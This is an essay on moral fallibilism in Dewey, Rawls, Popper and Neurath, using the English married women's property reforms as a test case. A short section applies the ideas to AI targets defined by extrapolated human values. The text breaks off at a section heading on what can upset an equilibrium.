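# Moral fallibilism: Dewey, Rawls and Popper on values that are never final, and what this means for AI built on extrapolated values

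## What does it mean to hold a moral view as settled but never final?

Moral fallibilism is the view that any moral belief, however well supported, may be mistaken and stays open to revision. It applies to ethics an idea that most philosophers accept about knowledge in general. A moral fallibilist can still be convinced that slavery is wrong, and campaign against it, while granting that no argument has put this or any other conviction beyond correction.

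Three twentieth-century philosophers worked out versions of this position in detail, though they started from different problems and disagreed on a good deal. John Dewey (1859–1952), an American pragmatist, treated value judgments as proposals that people test by living with the results. John Rawls (1921–2002), an American political philosopher, looked for a fit between particular moral judgments and general principles, adjusting either to fit the other. Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher of science, held that knowledge grows through criticism rather than proof, and extended this view to politics and ethics.

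A moral view is settled when people have good reasons for it, know of no serious reason against it, and act on it without reopening the question each time. It is final only if no future argument or experience could properly count against it, so a view can be settled without being final. Rawls, for example, expected any acceptable theory of justice to fit certain convictions, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are wrong. Yet he called these convictions only "provisional fixed points", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* points out.

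### Fallibilism, scepticism and relativism

The word "fallibilism" comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* gives the standard definition, that no belief can ever have rational support so strong that it leaves no room for doubt about its truth. "Fallible" means possibly false, so a fallibilist about physics may well think that most of it is true while accepting that any part of it could be false.

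This doubt is also a matter of evidence rather than feeling. Someone may feel no doubt about a belief that rests on poor grounds. The encyclopedia's example is a cruel dictator who, near death, honestly reports that his conscience does not trouble him. His report is evidence of how he feels, but it doesn't settle whether his conscience ought to trouble him. Conversely, a person can go through life never doubting that cruelty is wrong, have excellent grounds for that belief, and still be a fallibilist about it.

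Fallibilists hold that no support for a belief ever guarantees its truth. This would lead to scepticism, the view that no belief is justified, if justification required such a guarantee. Most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) think it doesn't, because evidence can be good without being conclusive. A student who worked hard, concentrated in the exam and has done well in similar ones has good reason to think she passed. If she did pass, then on the usual fallibilist account she knows it, even though she cannot rule out that she failed. Rescher (1998), in *Fallibilism*, makes the same point about natural science, where he thinks knowledge is available but "always provisional".

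Popper denied that anyone can prove a general theory or even show it to be probable, which strictly by the definition makes him a sceptic about justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites one of his followers, David Miller, as an example of a fallibilist who is also a sceptic of this kind. But Popper thought people could still prefer the theory that had stood up better to criticism, and this preference serves much of the purpose that justification serves for other philosophers.

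Relativism is the view that one moral standard can be better than another only from some standpoint. It concerns what makes a moral view right, whereas fallibilism concerns how good anyone's grounds for a view can be. People confuse the two because both seem to call for modesty, but a relativist can be quite certain. If a group's customs determine what is right for its members, a member who knows those customs well can be wrong about very little. But a fallibilist needs there to be something to be wrong about. To call an earlier view a mistake is to rank a later one above it, and a relativist can do that only from the later standpoint. So fallibilists usually reject relativism, though the definition of fallibilism doesn't require them to.

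### A settled rule and its undoing

Until the late nineteenth century, English common law, the body of law that judges built up case by case, treated a husband and wife as one person under a doctrine called coverture. The jurist William Blackstone wrote in his commentaries of 1765 (extracted in *William Blackstone on Marriage and Coverture*) that marriage suspended a woman's legal existence, or at least merged it into her husband's. A husband could not make a contract with his wife, since that would suppose she existed separately, and she could not sue for an injury without his agreement.

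Blackstone set property aside in that passage, but the consequences for property were severe. According to a University of St Andrews account of the Victorian law, a wife's personal property, meaning her earnings, investments and belongings such as jewellery, passed absolutely into her husband's control, and he could overrule any bequest she made of it. Land came under somewhat different rules, so the UK Parliament's short history, in which women gave up all property rights, is a little too sweeping.

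The rule had a moral defence as well as a legal one. Blackstone wrote that even the disabilities of a wife were mostly "intended for her protection and benefit". The rule was settled even though alternatives were known. Blackstone noted that the civil law, the tradition descended from Rome, treated spouses as two people with separate estates, and that the English church courts let a wife sue without her husband. Families who could afford it avoided the common law through equity, a separate body of rules under which a marriage settlement could protect property for the wife. Richard Keyser, who edited the extract for students, warns that Blackstone's summary does not give a full picture of how the law worked in practice.

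Parliament dismantled the rule in stages. The Divorce and Matrimonial Causes Act of 1857 denied a husband the earnings of a wife he had deserted, and gave divorced and legally separated women the property rights of single women. The *Act to amend the Law relating to the Property of Married Women* of 1870 gave a wife her own wages and earnings. The *Married Women's Property Act 1882* let a married woman acquire, hold and dispose of property, make contracts and sue as if she were single. A woman who married after the 1882 Act took effect kept both what she brought to the marriage and what she acquired later. A woman already married gained this right only over property that came to her after that date, so the old rule still governed what her husband had already received.

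*Married Women's Property Act 1882* (Women's Legal Landmarks, 2017) describes the Act as removing many but not all of the disadvantages of coverture. The historian Agnes Burt writes in *Reforming the Married State* (2020) that the Acts of 1870 and 1882 overturned much of the doctrine. According to the UK Parliament, women could not hold and dispose of property on the same terms as men until legislation in 1926.

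The reformers and their opponents both wanted sympathy in marriage but disagreed about which law served it. Rachel Ablow, in *'One Flesh,' One Person, and the 1870 Married Women's Property Act*, reports that the defenders of coverture thought it guaranteed sympathy between husband and wife, while many progressives replied that spouses could enter fully into each other's feelings only as legal equals. People also had to press the argument. Women's Legal Landmarks quotes Andy Hayward's judgment that the greatest triumph of 1882 was perhaps less the text of the Act than the organised lobbying behind it, which went back to Barbara Leigh Smith Bodichon and the Langham Place Group, a circle of women's rights campaigners.

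### Three different claims

People who say that moral views are never final may mean any of the following:

- Any moral view may be mistaken.
- Inquiry into moral questions should never be closed.
- There is no final answer to be found.

Moral fallibilism is the claim that any moral view may be mistaken. It concerns the grounds people have for their views. A person can accept it and still reject both the advice to keep inquiry open and the claim that no final answer exists.

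Someone can admit that a view may be wrong and still stop inquiring into it. Judges on a final court of appeal know that they sometimes get cases wrong, but their rulings still end the case because the parties have to be able to rely on the result. Similarly, someone might grant that the reformers who gave married women property rights in 1882 could have erred, and still hold that no parliament should ever again debate whether a wife may own her wages, because the debate itself would do harm. Fallibilism does give some support to keeping questions open, since closing a question throws away the chance to find out that a view is wrong. But concluding that a question should stay open requires a further premise, that the chance of catching an error is worth the effort and harm of looking for it. This premise is more plausible for some questions than for others.

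Fallibilism is also compatible with there being a final answer. Two and two necessarily make four, but a person may believe it because an unreliable teacher told her so, and even a careful proof uses methods that sometimes lead people astray. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such a belief as fallible because of how the person arrived at it, even though what she believes is a necessary truth. Popper at first thought that a sentence could be true or false only if someone had proved or refuted it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts how the logician Alfred Tarski changed his mind by explaining a definition of truth on which a sentence can be true without proof. In ethics, likewise, there might be one right way for spouses to hold property, which the Act of 1882 either matched or missed, although nobody could ever certify which. Peirce tied truth to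 the opinion on which inquirers would eventually agree.

Someone who denies that there is a final answer can also be content to stop asking. They may reason that if no stopping place is the right one, the present one will do.

A moral rule can need revising because it was wrong all along, or because the conditions that made it suitable have gone. Only the first involves a mistake, since a rule that suited its time still did so even if conditions later changed. A defender of Blackstone might say that coverture suited the households of 1765 and stopped suiting families in which wives earned wages outside the home. The reformers' argument about sympathy between spouses suggests instead that the rule had always been a poor way to secure what its defenders wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* reports that Dewey recognised both grounds for revision. He thought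 even the best-confirmed value judgments hold only provisionally, because circumstances change and because people may have missed better ways of living that they never tried.

The repeal of coverture is good evidence for fallibilism. Learned people defended coverture articulately on moral grounds for generations, and nearly everyone who considers it now thinks they were wrong. The repeal is much weaker evidence that no final answer exists, because it fits both the view that Parliament moved closer to a final answer and the view that it replaced one workable arrangement with a better one.

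### Neurath's ship

Fallibilists usually argue that we can revise any view while relying on others, even if all of them are open to revision. They borrow an image from Otto Neurath (1882–1945), an Austrian philosopher and social scientist in the Vienna Circle, a group that wanted to make philosophy scientific. Neurath compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never take it apart in dry dock to start again with the best materials.

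Neurath was writing about science, in reply to his colleague Rudolf Carnap, who held that some basic reports of observation, called protocol sentences, need no checking. In *Protocol Sentences* (1932), Neurath imagined a scholar named Kalon who can write with both hands at once. With his left hand Kalon records that at 3:16 he perceived only a table in the room, and with his right that at 3:16 he perceived only a bird. Scientists cannot keep both records, so they must drop at least one, although both are the kind of report that Carnap thought needed no checking. Neurath concluded that any sentence may have to be dropped. Scientists compare each new sentence with their existing system, and when the two conflict they either drop the sentence or change the system to fit it.

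He used the ship several times over three decades, and *Neurath's Ship Metaphor* (Zovko and Renić, 2024) collects the versions. In the 1921 version, when the sailors take away a beam they must put a new one in its place at once, using the rest of the ship as support. By the 1944 version they are turning a clumsy round vessel into a more fishlike one, using drifting timber as well as the old timber. So the sailors can replace any part, but never all of them at once, and given enough time they can change the whole shape. The American philosopher W. V. Quine made the image famous from 1960 onwards. In a later essay he described the sailor as someone who tentatively believes the whole of his inherited theory of the world but also believes that "some unidentified portions are wrong", which is a fair description of a moral fallibilist as well.

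The image closely fits one moral change, the reform of married women's property. The reformers kept the ideal of sympathy between spouses and used it to argue against the legal rule that was supposed to protect it. The lawmakers of 1882 likewise adapted an idea long familiar from equity. Their Act let a wife hold property as her "separate property" and removed the need for a trustee.

Zovko and Renić think Neurath's metaphor of rebuilding a ship at sea is a bad one, because crews repair hulls in dock and a ship that loses a plank at sea sinks. This does not refute Neurath's thesis about knowledge, but it does draw attention to something the image tends to hide, which is that some beliefs are much more dangerous to give up than others. Their other objection is more serious. If there is no standard outside the ship, then what counts as reasonable seems to be whatever the crew agrees on, and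 that agreement cannot show that the crew is reasonable. Neurath came close to accepting this. In 1937 he wrote that scientists can compare new ideas with those the sciences have historically accepted, but not with an unalterable standard of truth. A moral fallibilist who wants to avoid relativism cannot accept that remark as it stands, and has to explain how people can be wrong about their values when they have no final standard to check them against.

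### Extrapolated targets for AI

Whether values can be final is now a practical question in the design of artificial intelligence. An extrapolated target is an objective for an AI system defined as what people would want after idealised reflection, such as if they knew more or had thought for longer. The best-known example is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as a target for humanity as a whole. Its attraction is that nobody has to write today's moral views, including their errors, into a powerful machine. A system built this way in 1765 would not have had to adopt Blackstone's view of wives. But because the target is the outcome of reflection, the three claims about finality affect it differently. If moral views are merely fallible, there may well be an outcome to aim at, and the danger is that the system estimates it wrongly and acts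 on the estimate with too much confidence. If inquiry should never be closed, a system that treats its estimate as final does harm even when the estimate is good. And if there is no final answer, the definition may pick out nothing, or many incompatible things among which the system or its designers would have to choose. Long before Yudkowsky's proposal, Dewey objected to looking for the good in the desires people would have once inquiry was over because, on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, he thought that wanting to skip to the end of inquiry meant wanting to skip human life.

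## Why did Dewey hold that no end is final?

Dewey thought that people form their aims while acting, usually to get past some difficulty, and that pursuing an aim teaches them things they could not have known when they formed it. Some of what they learn may count against the aim itself. He therefore spoke of an "end-in-view", a foreseen result that guides action now and that people revise as they proceed. He contrasted it with the fixed ends, such as pleasure or perfection, that most moral philosophers had offered. He developed the idea in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) and *Theory of Valuation* (1939).

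### Habits and what interrupts them

Dewey believed that human beings are active before they have any purposes. A hungry newborn cries without aiming at anything. The crying brings food, the child notices the connection, and after that it can cry in order to get fed. Dewey gave a similar account of archery in *Human Nature and Conduct*. "Men do not shoot because targets exist," he wrote. People shot and threw things first, liked some of the results, and only then put up targets to make the activity more interesting.

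Dewey's claim that no end is final was part of his case against Aristotle, who thought that a human life has a built-in end, much as an acorn has the end of becoming an oak. Scientists gave up such ends in the seventeenth century, and Dewey thought moralists still held on to them because they were attached to old beliefs. The comparison with science supports his claim less than he wanted, since people, unlike acorns, have purposes. His better argument concerns how people acquire their purposes and what happens when they act on them.

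Most adult conduct is habitual. A custom is a habit that a group shares and teaches to its children, and it can outlast the reasons for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical people who give up a certain food because a disaster once followed a meal of it and they thought the gods were angry. Their descendants may still find the food disgusting without knowing why. People follow habits without paying attention, which saves effort but makes them slow to notice when a habit has started to do harm. They also grow attached to their customs and come to see them as right, so the strength of a moral conviction is poor evidence that it is sound.

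For Dewey, reflection begins when something interrupts a habit. The usual means may be missing, changed conditions may stop the habit from working, or people with different customs may have to live together. He wrote in *Theory of Valuation* that valuation takes place "only when there is something the matter" (quoted in Eames, 1961, *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation*). An end-in-view is thus an answer to a particular trouble, and a different trouble may need a different end.

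### The walker and the ditch

The encyclopedia develops an example from Dewey's work on reflective thinking. A woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch and hesitates. Then she starts to describe her difficulty, and each description is already a rough proposal, such as jumping across or using a bridge. To choose between them, she has to find out how wide the ditch is and whether there is a log nearby. Once she has found a log and a narrow place, she can describe the problem fully, and the description is also a solution, which is to drag the log to the narrowest point and walk over.

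So far her goal of reaching the lake has stayed fixed, and she has reasoned only about how to get there. Then she notices that the log is narrow at one end. She has poor balance, and a fall would injure her badly. She also sees a hungry-looking bear on the far side. The narrow log is a reason against this means of reaching the lake, while the bear is a reason against going there at all, and either might persuade her to stay where she is. When she set out, she thought it would be good to get to the lake, but she did not know what getting there would involve or what she would meet on the other side.

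Dewey held that it is irrational to treat an end as settled before looking into these things. On a view often associated with David Hume, people get their ends from their desires and use reason only to find the means. Dewey's walker also reasons about the end.

Dewey thought that a person choosing an end also has to consider what comes after it. He compared an end to a harbour that a sailor steers for. When the sailor arrives, his activity changes direction rather than stopping, because he now has cargo to unload or a new voyage to prepare. Whatever people achieve becomes a condition of what they do next, so every end is also a means to something else, and none is final. Philosophers call this Dewey's means-end continuum.

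The end-in-view is also a means in another sense. In a reply to the Russian revolutionary Leon Trotsky, republished after Dewey's death, Dewey (1964) distinguished a builder's idea of a house from the finished house. The idea is a tool for directing the work, and like other tools it can turn out to be badly made. Trotsky had defended revolutionary methods by their end, the liberation of mankind. Dewey was willing to accept that as an end-in-view, but he thought it obliged Trotsky to examine every method that might lead there and judge each by its likely results. Trotsky had instead deduced the method, class struggle, from a supposed law of history. Dewey added that even if the law were real, the deduction would be no substitute for examining consequences.

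Dewey's complaint against fixed ends was partly moral. A person who settles on one consequence as *the* end has an excuse for ignoring the others. In *Human Nature and Conduct* he imagined someone who lies to save a man's soul. Even if the lie worked, it would still damage trust as lies usually do. He compared such a person to someone who holds a finger so close to his eye that it hides a mountain, and concludes that the finger is bigger. He thought statesmen did this with the welfare of their own country and businessmen with success, but that everyone does it when they want something badly enough. He argued that people who judge only by motives make the same mistake, because they select a feeling, "meaning well", as the one result that matters.

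Dewey still thought people needed ideals. But he thought a wish becomes an aim only when someone works out how to achieve it. In his example, many people must have wished for light without the trouble of oil lamps, but the wish became an aim when Edison studied how glowing things such as electric conductors produce light and set about reproducing the process. Dewey thought moral ideals mostly remain wishes, so people can admire them while acting out of habit.

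### Prizing and appraising

Dewey distinguished two meanings of "valuing". To prize something is to like it or hold it dear, and to tend to pursue it or look after it. To appraise something is to judge whether it deserves to be prized, given what it takes to get it and what follows from having it. A child who shouts with delight at an ice cream is prizing it. If she says "I like ice cream", she is reporting that she prizes it, which still isn't a value judgment.

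An adult who finds that ice cream makes her ill has reason to appraise it. She might give it up, take pills that prevent the symptoms, or buy a lactose-free kind. Suppose she finds that the lactose-free kind tastes just as good and that the pills are a nuisance. She then wants something different from before, and she knows why. Appraisal can therefore change what people prize as well as how they get it, and this is the feature of the account that matters most for finality.

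In *The Construction Of Good*, a chapter of *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), Dewey compared the difference between the desired and the desirable to that between the eaten and the edible. That something has been eaten is a fact about the past. That it is edible is a claim about what will happen to people who eat it, which requires knowledge. Similarly, the fact that people desire something raises the question of whether it is desirable but doesn't answer it. Jennifer Welchman compares Dewey's view with a criticism that the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars made of theories of perception. Sellars argued that a person learns nothing from a bare sensation until she interprets it, and Dewey similarly denied that people's passions simply give them their values.

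Dewey held that deliberation is not a calculation with fixed weights, because a person has to set the weights again for each occasion. A man buying a suit usually cares more about price and durability than about style. But if he needs this suit for job interviews, style may matter more than usual, and if he will wear it once and then be able to afford better, durability may hardly matter. His usual priorities come from earlier purchases and may be wrong for this one.

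Dewey had trouble saying how prizing and appraising are related. Eames argues that if they are wholly different kinds of experience, Dewey has to explain how a judgment can be faithful to the raw liking it is about. If they differ only in degree, his theory risks reducing all value to immediate feeling, or reducing everything to thought. Late in life, Dewey admitted that he had drawn the line too sharply in some earlier writings, and called the two phases in a single development. Eames finds this vague but thinks other parts of Dewey's philosophy could repair it. Dewey's argument against final ends doesn't depend on the repair, since appraisal can change what people prize whether the two differ in kind or in degree. But the vagueness is a problem for his account of how people test their values, because the result of a test is itself something that somebody likes or dislikes.

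### Value judgments as experiments

Dewey thought that a value judgment is a kind of prediction that acting in a certain way will have certain results, and that people will value those results. People test the judgment by acting on it and seeing whether they value the results. A general moral rule works in the same way, as he explained in *The Construction Of Good*. Like a law in physics, it is "a formula of the way to respond when specified conditions present themselves".

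People don't have to try everything, because they can reason from what happened in similar cases and imagine an action before performing it, as the walker does when she pictures herself on the log. Dewey objected to treating inherited moral standards as final, but he didn't want to abandon them. He wrote that a complete break with custom would probably produce chaos, and that past experience supplies the tools for judging new cases.

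Dewey had two reasons for holding even the best-confirmed value judgments provisionally. One is that circumstances change, though this may alter only how a basic standard applies. The other is that people may have missed a better way of living. That would remain possible even if circumstances never changed, because a judgment that has passed every test has only beaten the alternatives that somebody thought of and tried. Dewey compared the search for a single best way of life to the search for a house that would be ideal in all times and places. Anyone who claimed to have found such a way of life would discourage people from imagining a better one.

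The comparison with science is weakest where people judge the result. A physicist can check a prediction with an instrument that the prediction doesn't influence, whereas people test a way of living by how they respond to it, and it may have shaped those responses. Someone brought up to obey may be quite satisfied with obedience. Dewey knew this and, according to the encyclopedia, didn't think people should take such responses at face value. Some regrets come only from an old habit that is hard to change, and some complaints are unreasonable, but people can examine these responses in turn. He also relied on more than one kind of evidence: what people want on reflection, what others claim from them, and what observers approve or condemn. None of these settles a question alone. These checks make self-deception harder to keep up, but they don't give people a neutral instrument.

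### Married women's property as a test case

The English law of married women's property is a good test of Dewey's account. Under coverture, a husband's control of his wife's earnings was a habit in Dewey's sense, since families and lawyers could rely on it without asking whether it was wise. It clearly failed when a husband deserted his wife and could still claim what she earned. Parliament at first remedied little more than that, then took a wider view of what was wrong in the Act of 1870 and a wider one still in the Act of 1882. Dewey would have expected this, because he thought people often misdescribe their problem at first, just as a doctor whose treatment fails may have to reconsider the diagnosis.

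The reformers also changed their idea of the end by examining the means. Once people asked whether coverture produced the sympathy between spouses that its defenders claimed, they had to ask what kind of sympathy they wanted. The remedy had already been partly tried, since marriage settlements had given richer families some experience of marriages in which a wife's property was not simply her husband's.

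Coverture also made its own effects hard to see. A wife needed her husband's agreement to sue, so the people who suffered most from the rule had the least power to report what it did. Dewey thought that anyone in authority "is likely to be isolated from the real needs of others", and that moral insight comes from the claims people make on one another. He valued democracy largely because officials can learn through free speech and elections what their policies are doing. Women could not vote for Parliament in 1882, which helps to explain why organised lobbying mattered so much. A society can regard its rules as provisional and still never revise them if nobody hears from the people they harm.

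But the reformers may not have been running an experiment. In a review of *Theory of Valuation*, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse wrote that ideas such as the rights of man first gained momentum among thinkers such as Locke and Montesquieu, and that nobody meant them to be verified by observation. A campaigner who said that a wife had a right to her wages was not predicting that people would like the results. She would hardly have withdrawn the claim if surveys had found that couples were slightly less contented after 1882.

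Dewey had part of an answer. He thought that claims of right come from other people and carry an authority that desires lack, and he didn't define the right as whatever promotes the good. The task, for him, was to find principles everyone could reasonably agree on. On this view, a wife's complaint is evidence against the rule even if the rule makes the household happier. He still regarded the resulting principles as hypotheses, open to correction in light of later complaints. The campaigner might accept that she could be wrong about what justice requires but deny that her mistake would show up as dissatisfaction with the results. If she is right about this, people can discover some moral errors by argument alone, and Dewey's account of testing is too narrow. His case for keeping ends open to revision would survive, because arguments can unsettle an end just as results can.

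### Does the regress need a final end?

Critics have long objected that Dewey describes the value of things only as means. If the log is good because it gets the walker to the lake, and the lake is good because of something else, then something must be good in itself or the reasons never end.

Dewey agreed that deliberation has to stop somewhere. He wrote that judgment at some point meets "the brute act of holding something dear as its limit". The walker's fear of injury is such a limit. She doesn't question it while deciding about the log, but she could on another occasion. Someone who climbs mountains, or who has to cross a ditch to reach a drowning child, may well reconsider how much weight to give her own safety.

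Dewey accepted that people enjoy things for their own sake. In *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), he described a man who at different times enjoys talking with friends, hearing a symphony, eating, reading and earning money. Each of these has a place in the man's life that nothing else can fill. He has no reason to rank them until he must give one up for another, and then he has to compare them by some further end. That end may differ from one choice to the next.

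So the regress argument shows only that every deliberation must stop somewhere. It doesn't follow that all deliberations must stop at the same place, just as all journeys end somewhere but not all in the same place.

The objection also gains force from an ambiguity in "final". Johnson (2019), in *Normative Pragmatic Selfhood*, uses the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's distinction between how people value a thing and where its value comes from. People may value something for its own sake even though its value depends on its relations to other things. For example, the owner of a wedding ring may treasure it for itself, but would not do so without its history. Whether a value is open to revision is a separate question. Dewey rejected both value that is independent of all context and ends that are beyond revision, but neither position commits him to denying that people value things for their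 own sake.

Enjoying another person's suffering is a harder case, because it seems bad whatever it leads to. Dewey could say that decent people despise it at once, without checking its effects. But he thought that justifying their contempt required mentioning what such a disposition typically does, including to the character of the person who indulges it. Many people will feel that the enjoyment would be vile even if it never led to cruelty. They can still be fallibilists, so their disagreement with Dewey is more about what makes a value judgment true than about whether one is ever final.

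Richardson (1998), in *Truth and Ends in Dewey's Pragmatism*, thinks that Dewey struggled with the place of final ends for most of his career and never satisfactorily resolved it. He also points out that showing that deliberation depends on context does not by itself refute those who believe in a fixed human nature with fixed goods. They can say that every reasonable end-in-view is one of these goods, such as health or friendship, worked out for a particular situation. The ditch example is indeed compatible with a permanent list of human goods that includes both safety and recreation. To rule out such a list, Dewey needs his other argument, that nobody has tried all the alternatives, and this argument shows only that nobody can be sure a list is complete and correct.

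### Are means and ends on the same footing?

Another objection is that the relation between means and ends isn't symmetrical. A patient puts up with the drill to get healthy teeth, and would happily have the teeth without it. Dewey seems to treat all means as parts of their ends, as flour is part of bread, but the drill isn't part of the healthy teeth.

The walker example raises a similar doubt. When she decides against crossing, it is natural to say that she finds the lake as attractive as ever and has only given up a plan for getting there. On this view, Dewey confuses a goal with the plan for reaching it, and what looks like revising an end is only a decision that reaching it is not worth what it would take.

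Much of what Dewey wrote avoids this objection. In *The Construction Of Good* he put means and ends "on exactly the same level with respect to the attention and care they demand". Someone can give the drill as much care as the teeth without liking it. A painter who claims to love pictures but despises brushes and canvas probably doesn't love pictures very much. In a passage of *Theory of Valuation* that McDonald quotes, Dewey judged how much a person values an end more by the trouble she takes over the means than by how precious she says the end is.

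But Dewey sometimes made a stronger claim, as in *Human Nature and Conduct*, where he called means and ends two ways of regarding the same actuality. The drill is a counterexample. He was also inclined to think that bad means spoil the end. Lies do tend to destroy trust, and violent revolutions have often produced violent governments, but whether bad means spoil the end depends on the particular case. An unpleasant medicine, for example, can restore a person to perfect health.

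Dewey's conclusion that no end is final requires only that learning about means and consequences can sometimes give people reason to value an end differently, and it clearly does. The man with the suit comes to care about style more than he did. Someone who trains for years to be a surgeon may discover during the training that she wanted the prestige and doesn't want the work. She no longer wants what she set out to get, which is different from still wanting it but finding the sacrifice too great. The objection is right that many changes of plan leave the goal as it was, so Dewey was wrong if he thought that every inquiry into means puts the end in question. But any end could be called into question, and nobody can tell beforehand which inquiries will do so.

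### Growth

Dewey did sometimes name a general aim. In *Reconstruction in Philosophy* (1920) he wrote that growth is the only moral end, by which he meant a continuing process of development and improvement, not a final state. He valued learning as part of living well and not only for what it leads to, which is also why he saw no attraction in skipping to the end of inquiry.

Growth looks very much like the kind of final end that Dewey said did not exist. One reply is that growth cannot stop inquiry, since nobody finishes growing, and that it describes the condition in which people can keep revising their other ends. That is true, but growth is still an aim by which he judged everything else. The German philosopher Axel Honneth, whom Richardson cites, saw an unresolved conflict in Dewey's moral theory between recommending a method and recommending a goal.

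Richardson's solution is to admit final ends into pragmatism. He treats truth as an end that directs inquiry without being a quantity to maximise, and growth could do the same for conduct. Johnson likewise treats growth as an end in itself while denying that its value is intrinsic. If Dewey had accepted something like this, he would have had to say that growth is final in that people rightly value it for its own sake, and provisional in that experience could count against it. It is hard to see what experience could do so. Suppose that some people lived contentedly by unchanging customs while others kept learning and were restless. Each group might prefer its own life, and Dewey would have to decide whose preference was better evidence. He would probably trust people who had tried both, but those people would already have grown.

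The other objection is that people can grow in bad directions, as a burglar does when he gets better at burglary. Dewey raised this example in *Experience and Education* (1938) and answered that the test is whether growth in one direction makes growth in other directions easier or harder. The burglar's skill looks like growth only if one considers burglary alone. It makes other growth harder, because he has to hide much of his life, other people have reason not to trust him, and he loses what he might have learned from them.

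This answer works better for criminals than for people whom the law protects. Under coverture a husband could use his wife's money to educate himself, travel and build up a business, and one kind of growth might well lead to another. To condemn the arrangement, Dewey has to count the wife's growth as well as the husband's. He did count it, since he wanted people to judge their conduct by its consequences for everyone, and he argued for including everyone on the grounds that a society that ignores some of its members loses what it could learn from them. But the reformers thought a wife should keep her wages because they were hers, not because Parliament would learn something from her. Dewey could agree with them by appealing to his separate account of the right, in which other people's claims have their own authority, but growth would then no longer be the only moral end.

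## Why can a Rawlsian reflective equilibrium always be upset?

The campaigners who said that a wife's wages belonged to her could be sure of it without a general theory of property. Rawls took convictions of this kind as the starting point for moral theory. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he described how a person can look for principles that fit her convictions, change the principles where they fit badly, and sometimes change the convictions instead. When the two agree, and she knows why they agree, she has reached reflective equilibrium. Rawls thought that her views were then as justified as they could be for the time being, but that a new case or argument could upset the equilibrium.

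The American philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed the method of reflective equilibrium as a way of justifying rules of inference, and Rawls brought it into ethics and named it (Beisbart and Brun 2024, *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*). Goodman thought that nobody could prove such rules from outside. People amend a rule if it permits inferences they cannot accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, warns against taking the comparison with logic too far, because Rawls also required that rational people would choose the principles, and rules of inference need not meet that requirement.

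### Which judgments a person starts from

Rawls admitted only considered judgments, those "in which our moral capacities are most likely to be displayed without distortion". The person must be reasonably well informed and calm, must not stand to gain or lose by the answer, and must not be hesitant about it. The judgment may concern a single case, such as the sacking of a particular worker, or a general principle, such as treating like cases alike.

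These conditions mostly concern the circumstances in which a person judges, and she can meet them all and still be badly wrong. Some philosophers have therefore proposed excluding unjustified beliefs at the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the method reject this, because the method's purpose is to work out which moral beliefs are justified. If mistakes can enter at the start, the person must be free to discard them later, so her initial judgments cannot be final.

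### Working from both ends

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls connected principles and judgments through an imaginary choice. People choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, wealth or social position. Rawls argued that if the conditions of the choice are fair, the principles people would choose are fair too. But a fair choice can plausibly be described in more than one way, and Hübner's *Three Remarks on "Reflective Equilibrium"* shows how much the choice of principles depends on the description.

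Suppose the choosers must pick between two societies of a hundred people. In the first, ninety people have a standard of living of 100 and ten have 10. In the second, ninety have 60 and ten have 40. If the choosers know these numbers and have an equal chance of being anyone, they may well pick the first society, because its average is higher (91 against 58). The economist John Harsanyi argued this way for a form of utilitarianism. If the choosers know only which levels exist, and not how many people are at each, they cannot work out an average. Rawls thought they would then pick the second society, because its worst-off people have 40 rather than 10. This led him to the "difference principle", under which social and economic inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off.

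Someone deciding how much the choosers should know can revise either the description of the choice or her own judgments. If she is convinced that it is unjust to leave ten people at 10 when they could have had 40, she has a reason to keep the numbers from the choosers. If she finds it arbitrary to hide the numbers, she may decide instead that she was giving the ten too much weight. Rawls described going back and forth until a reasonable description of the choice yields principles that match the person's judgments, "duly pruned and adjusted".

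Rawls gave no formula for whether a person should give up a principle or a judgment when the two conflict. She gives up whichever she finds harder to believe after thinking about both. He did say that she is especially likely to drop a judgment when she can explain it in a way that undermines her confidence in it and the principle supplies a verdict she can accept. For example, someone who condemned a strike might realise that she did so on the morning it made her late for work.

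### Narrow, wide and radical equilibrium

A person could easily bring her principles and judgments into agreement by considering only principles close to what she already thinks. Rawls called the result narrow reflective equilibrium. It describes her sense of justice more or less as it was, with a few irregularities smoothed out.

Wide reflective equilibrium requires a person to consider every principle she might plausibly come to accept and the philosophical arguments for each. Rawls wrote that her sense of justice "may or may not undergo a radical shift" as a result. He thought moral philosophers should be interested in wide equilibrium.

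The American philosopher Norman Daniels extended the idea by stressing background theories, such as accounts of what a person is, what morality does in a society, and how societies work. A principle gains support if it fits a background theory the person has good reason to believe. This would be circular if she believed the theory only because it led to the principle, so Daniels added an "independence constraint", which requires the judgments that support the theory to be at least partly different from the judgments the principle is meant to fit. Mikhail complains that Daniels also changed what reflective equilibrium is about. For Rawls, both kinds of equilibrium describe a part of human psychology, the sense of justice that people have or would come to have, whereas Daniels wanted to separate wide equilibrium from psychology.

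Michael DePaul, another American philosopher, distinguished a conservative version of the method from a radical one. In the conservative version, a person revises her judgments only to remove conflicts among them, and which ones survive depends on how strongly she initially held each. DePaul remarked that once she had listed her initial judgments, perhaps a machine could do the rest. In the radical version, she may change any judgment if reflection persuades her to, however firmly she once held it. Experiences other than argument can also properly change her mind. Knight (2006), in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, defends a radical version and gives the example of a white middle-class man who watches a film about the daily lives of black working-class women. Even if the film contains no philosophy, it can make up for something missing from his upbringing.

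DePaul thought most philosophers had the conservative version of reflective equilibrium in mind. This is unfair to Rawls, who allowed for a radical shift, though Knight notes that Rawls did not discuss sources of change other than philosophy.

### What can upset an equilibrium

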